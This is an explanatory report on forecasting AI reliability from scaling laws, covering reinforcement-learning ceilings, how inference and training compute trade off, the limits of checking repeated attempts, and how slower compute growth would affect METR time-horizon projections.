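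Performance is harder to forecast on tasks that small models never solve. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving the models help, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden. Success rises smoothly with the amount of help, and more help acts much like more compute. They fitted one formula to both, then set the help to zero to predict unaided performance. Using models trained with at most 10^20 calculations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, while a standard scaling law's was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

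How well loss predicts benchmark results also depends on the text used to measure it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models by loss on general web text, and the ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the models' results on hard benchmarks. They then gave the models expert solutions and measured how well each model predicted the expert's next token. Combining several such measures raised the correlation to 0.81. During a training run, measures of this kind roughly halved the forecast error over an 18-fold increase in compute.

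Forecast errors of 2 to 4 points are small for a success rate of 26%, but they are larger than the whole error rate of a model that succeeds 99% of the time. These methods can help predict when a model will start to solve a kind of task, but not yet whether its error rate will settle at 1% or 3%. Hints make tasks easier so that weak models succeed often enough to measure. Measuring rare failures would require tasks that get harder in small steps until a dependable model fails often enough to measure.

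### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

A plateau is much easier to find in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on such training and fitted an S-curve:

R(C) = R0 + (R_max − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^g)

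R0 is the starting success rate, R_max is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and g sets how steep the curve is.

In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics for 100,000 processor-hours and tested it on 1,000 problems held out of the training. From the first half of the run they estimated a ceiling of 64.5%, and the success rate did level off near 65%, which leaves an error floor of about 35%. With their estimate of 1.7 for g, the part of the error rate above the floor halves, late in training, each time compute grows by half. Most of the possible improvement therefore takes relatively little compute, and after that the error rate stays close to the floor.

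A forecaster who used a power law instead would have missed the plateau and expected the errors to disappear. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same first half, it predicted an eventual success rate of 100%, though the prediction fell to 74% when they left out more of the early results.

The ceiling is specific to one model, one set of training problems and one training method. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of an earlier version of the method from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems and more room for written reasoning also raised it. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and overtook the small model using a sixth of the small model's reinforcement-learning compute. Developers change all of these between generations, so the best models can improve steadily even if each training run plateaus. Some of the errors that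 remain at the ceiling may also come from faulty problems, which would affect every method equally.

Short training runs usually can't reveal the ceiling on a model's score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared an S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. For mathematics, their forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute used in the fit, but they were noisier for coding and planning. Scores typically level off only late in training, beyond the amount of compute most researchers can afford.

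### What an improvement costs

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers, mainly by letting it reason at greater length. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared this with adding compute for reinforcement learning, using charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models. Raising the success rate on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute at answer time. The same rise took about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

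The rise in success rate from 20% to 80% increases the odds of success sixteenfold, or four doublings. Each doubling took about 3.2 times the compute at answer time or 10 times the reinforcement-learning compute. If the same ratios held at higher success rates, cutting errors from 20% to 10% would take about four times the compute at answer time or 15 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Ord notes that some models and benchmarks level off below 80%, so the next halving of the error rate may take much more compute or be impossible.

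A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, but longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive. Ord estimates that most of the first reasoning models' advantage at launch came from producing about 30 times as much reasoning. Users who want fewer errors may therefore have to pay more for every task.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the burden lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, Ord's ratio implies that a user who kept spending the same amount per task could see the odds of success double every six to nine months. But cheaper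 models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the real gain may be smaller.

Epoch AI also considers the evidence for the factor of 10,000 thin, because OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its best-known chart and there were few points for estimating the slopes. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as fast as a common older one.

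### Repeated attempts, with and without a check

Extra compute also lets a system attempt the same task several times. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can recognize a correct answer.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of attempts at each of 80 tasks, on 30% of attempts at each of 10 others, and never at the last 10. With one attempt per task, it averages 75% correct. With eleven attempts per task and a perfect way to check answers, such as a proof checker, the user gets a correct answer on about 90% of the tasks. Without a check, the user can take the majority answer, which is correct on about 81% of the tasks if the wrong answers to each task always agree. Voting removes the occasional errors on the 80 easier tasks, but it makes errors more likely on the 10 tasks where the model succeeds 30% of the time.

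Krajewski and colleagues measured the gain from repeated attempts on programming tasks with automatic tests. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, and it fell faster for models trained with more compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) likewise found that success improves more steeply with training compute when models get more attempts. A better model thus gains more from each retry, which is useful mainly where a program can check the results.

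Real checks are rarely perfect. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and w the chance that the check accepts a wrong one. If the user repeats the task until the check accepts an answer, and it accepts every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p) × w / (p + (1 − p) × w)

If a check accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, 4.8% of accepted answers are wrong on a task where the model succeeds half the time, and 31% are wrong on a task where it succeeds once in ten tries. More attempts don't lower these error rates, because they also give the model more chances to get a wrong answer accepted. The check sets a minimum error rate, which is highest on the tasks where people most want to use retries.

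### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Training compute for leading models has been growing by a factor of four to five a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). At that pace, the reducible part of the text loss halves about every two and a half years.

Five more years of fourfold annual growth would make training runs about a thousand times larger. Better chips would provide part of that increase, but the rest would require more money, chips and electricity. OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, which Whitfill and colleagues converted into compute, imply growth close to the past rate until about 2028 and slower growth after that. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that continuing the trend beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

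Human text will become scarce too. At Chinchilla's ratio, data has to grow as fast as model size. Starting from 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term halves at 9 trillion, again at 62 trillion and again at about 410 trillion. Ten times more usable text would allow only 1.2 more halvings, so the exact size of the world's supply makes little difference. Developers also use data faster than this ratio suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers train small models on far more text so that they take less compute to run.

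Developers can stretch a limited supply of text by repeating it or having a model paraphrase it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tested both methods on models of up to 600 million parameters. On every task, models with the same loss on fresh text got about the same score, whichever kind of data they were trained on. Recycled text therefore did not seem to cause gaps in ability that the loss failed to reveal, although these models were tiny by current standards. Reinforcement learning needs even less human writing. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on its own attempts at about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through the set several times. The scarce resource in reinforcement learning is tasks with answers that a program can check.

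The first limit to arrive could be on the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, one of the first openly documented reasoning models, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its initial training, according to Khatri and colleagues. At that ratio, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total compute for the training run by only about a third. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about equal amounts for both. Another tenfold increase from there multiplies the total by 5.5.

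Ord concluded in November 2025 that one or two more jumps in reasoning ability were possible before growth in reinforcement learning compute slowed to about the pace of total compute. By Ord's ratio, if compute then grows fourfold a year, the odds of success double only every 20 months. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon already showed this slowdown, with rapid growth up to o3 and then a return to the earlier, slower pace. METR's latest doubling time doesn't fit a general slowdown, but it describes the 50% horizon, so it doesn't rule out a slowdown at 80%.

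### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizons. It starts from the assumption that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They then derive

growth of horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

where all growth rates are logarithmic. To estimate s, they compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same methods. They got 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute if the algorithms stay the same. METR's past trend then implies that efficiency improved about 3.5 times a year, though the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 times.

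The formula gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to reduce errors. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, as for Claude Opus 4.6, errors on easy tasks halve when the horizon grows 3.2-fold, which takes about 13 times the effective compute. With training compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and errors halve about once a year. With compute growth alone, they would halve every 22 months.

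Whitfill and colleagues also assume that algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. When compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows with it, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. They applied this assumption to OpenAI's spending forecast.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | 2 years |
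| One-month horizon at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week horizon at 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

The delay grows with the required success rate because models reach the same task length later at 80% than at 50%, so more of the wait falls in the period of slow compute growth. A compute slowdown would therefore delay dependable agents more than impressive demonstrations. The last row allows s to fall as compute grows. The data weakly support this, since the horizons of the largest models in the two families levelled off slightly, but part of that levelling disappeared after adjusting for how efficiently those models had used their compute.

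The forecast is already somewhat dated because it extends a doubling time of seven months. At METR's latest pace of 3.6 months, starting from 27 hours, a one-month horizon (about 170 working hours) would arrive in the second half of 2027. If growth slowed to half that rate now, the one-month horizon would arrive in mid-2028, still before the date Whitfill and colleagues give for no slowdown. In 2024 and 2025, horizons grew twice as fast as before although total compute did not, so *METR Time Horizons* concludes that horizons can't depend on total compute as rigidly as the model assumes.

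### From slower inputs to a plateau

The argument that reliability will plateau because growth in inputs will slow has four premises: growth in inputs caused most of the past improvement, this growth will soon slow, nothing else will make up for the slowdown, and slower growth leads to a plateau.

Growing inputs probably caused most of the improvement. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that additional training compute contributed slightly more than better algorithms, although the split is very uncertain. In their model, better algorithms themselves come from more compute for experiments. But some progress did not need larger inputs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculated that switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data to Chinchilla's was equivalent to multiplying compute by between 1.75 and 4, depending on model size.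 Reinforcement learning, which was then a small part of the budget, contributed a lot to the speed-up that came with reasoning models.

The premise that growth will slow is the best supported. Reinforcement learning's share of compute can't rise much beyond where it was heading in late 2025, and total compute can't keep growing fourfold a year for decades. The timing of the slowdown is far less certain, because it depends on how much investors will pay.

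AI-assisted research is the main thing that could make up for a slowdown. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software behind their successors, which then improve it further. Many copies of a system could work in parallel, day and night. But the copies and the experiments that test their ideas all need compute, so a shortage of compute would weaken the loop too.

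Whitfill and colleagues exclude this loop from their main model, but an appendix adds research labor. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50% if the workforce keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did. With the same constants, if compute had been growing fourfold a year, research labor would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to cancel the slowdown completely, which is faster than any company can hire. AI agents might supply that labor, but only if their work replaces that of researchers. The evidence so far is mixed. Google DeepMind saw no significant overall speed-up in October 2026, while METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before.

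The last premise is the weakest. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, if compute grows half as fast, the time errors on easy tasks take to halve rises from about 12 months to 23. The error rate still falls by a constant fraction each period, so improvement remains steady and there is no floor. But the trend would bend in the year of the slowdown, and someone could easily mistake that for the start of a plateau.

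If compute stopped growing exponentially and algorithms stopped improving, error rates would come very close to a plateau. Suppose developers added only an amount of compute equal to today's total each year. They would need 12 years to reach 13 times today's amount, which would halve the error rate once. The next halving would take about 150 more years.
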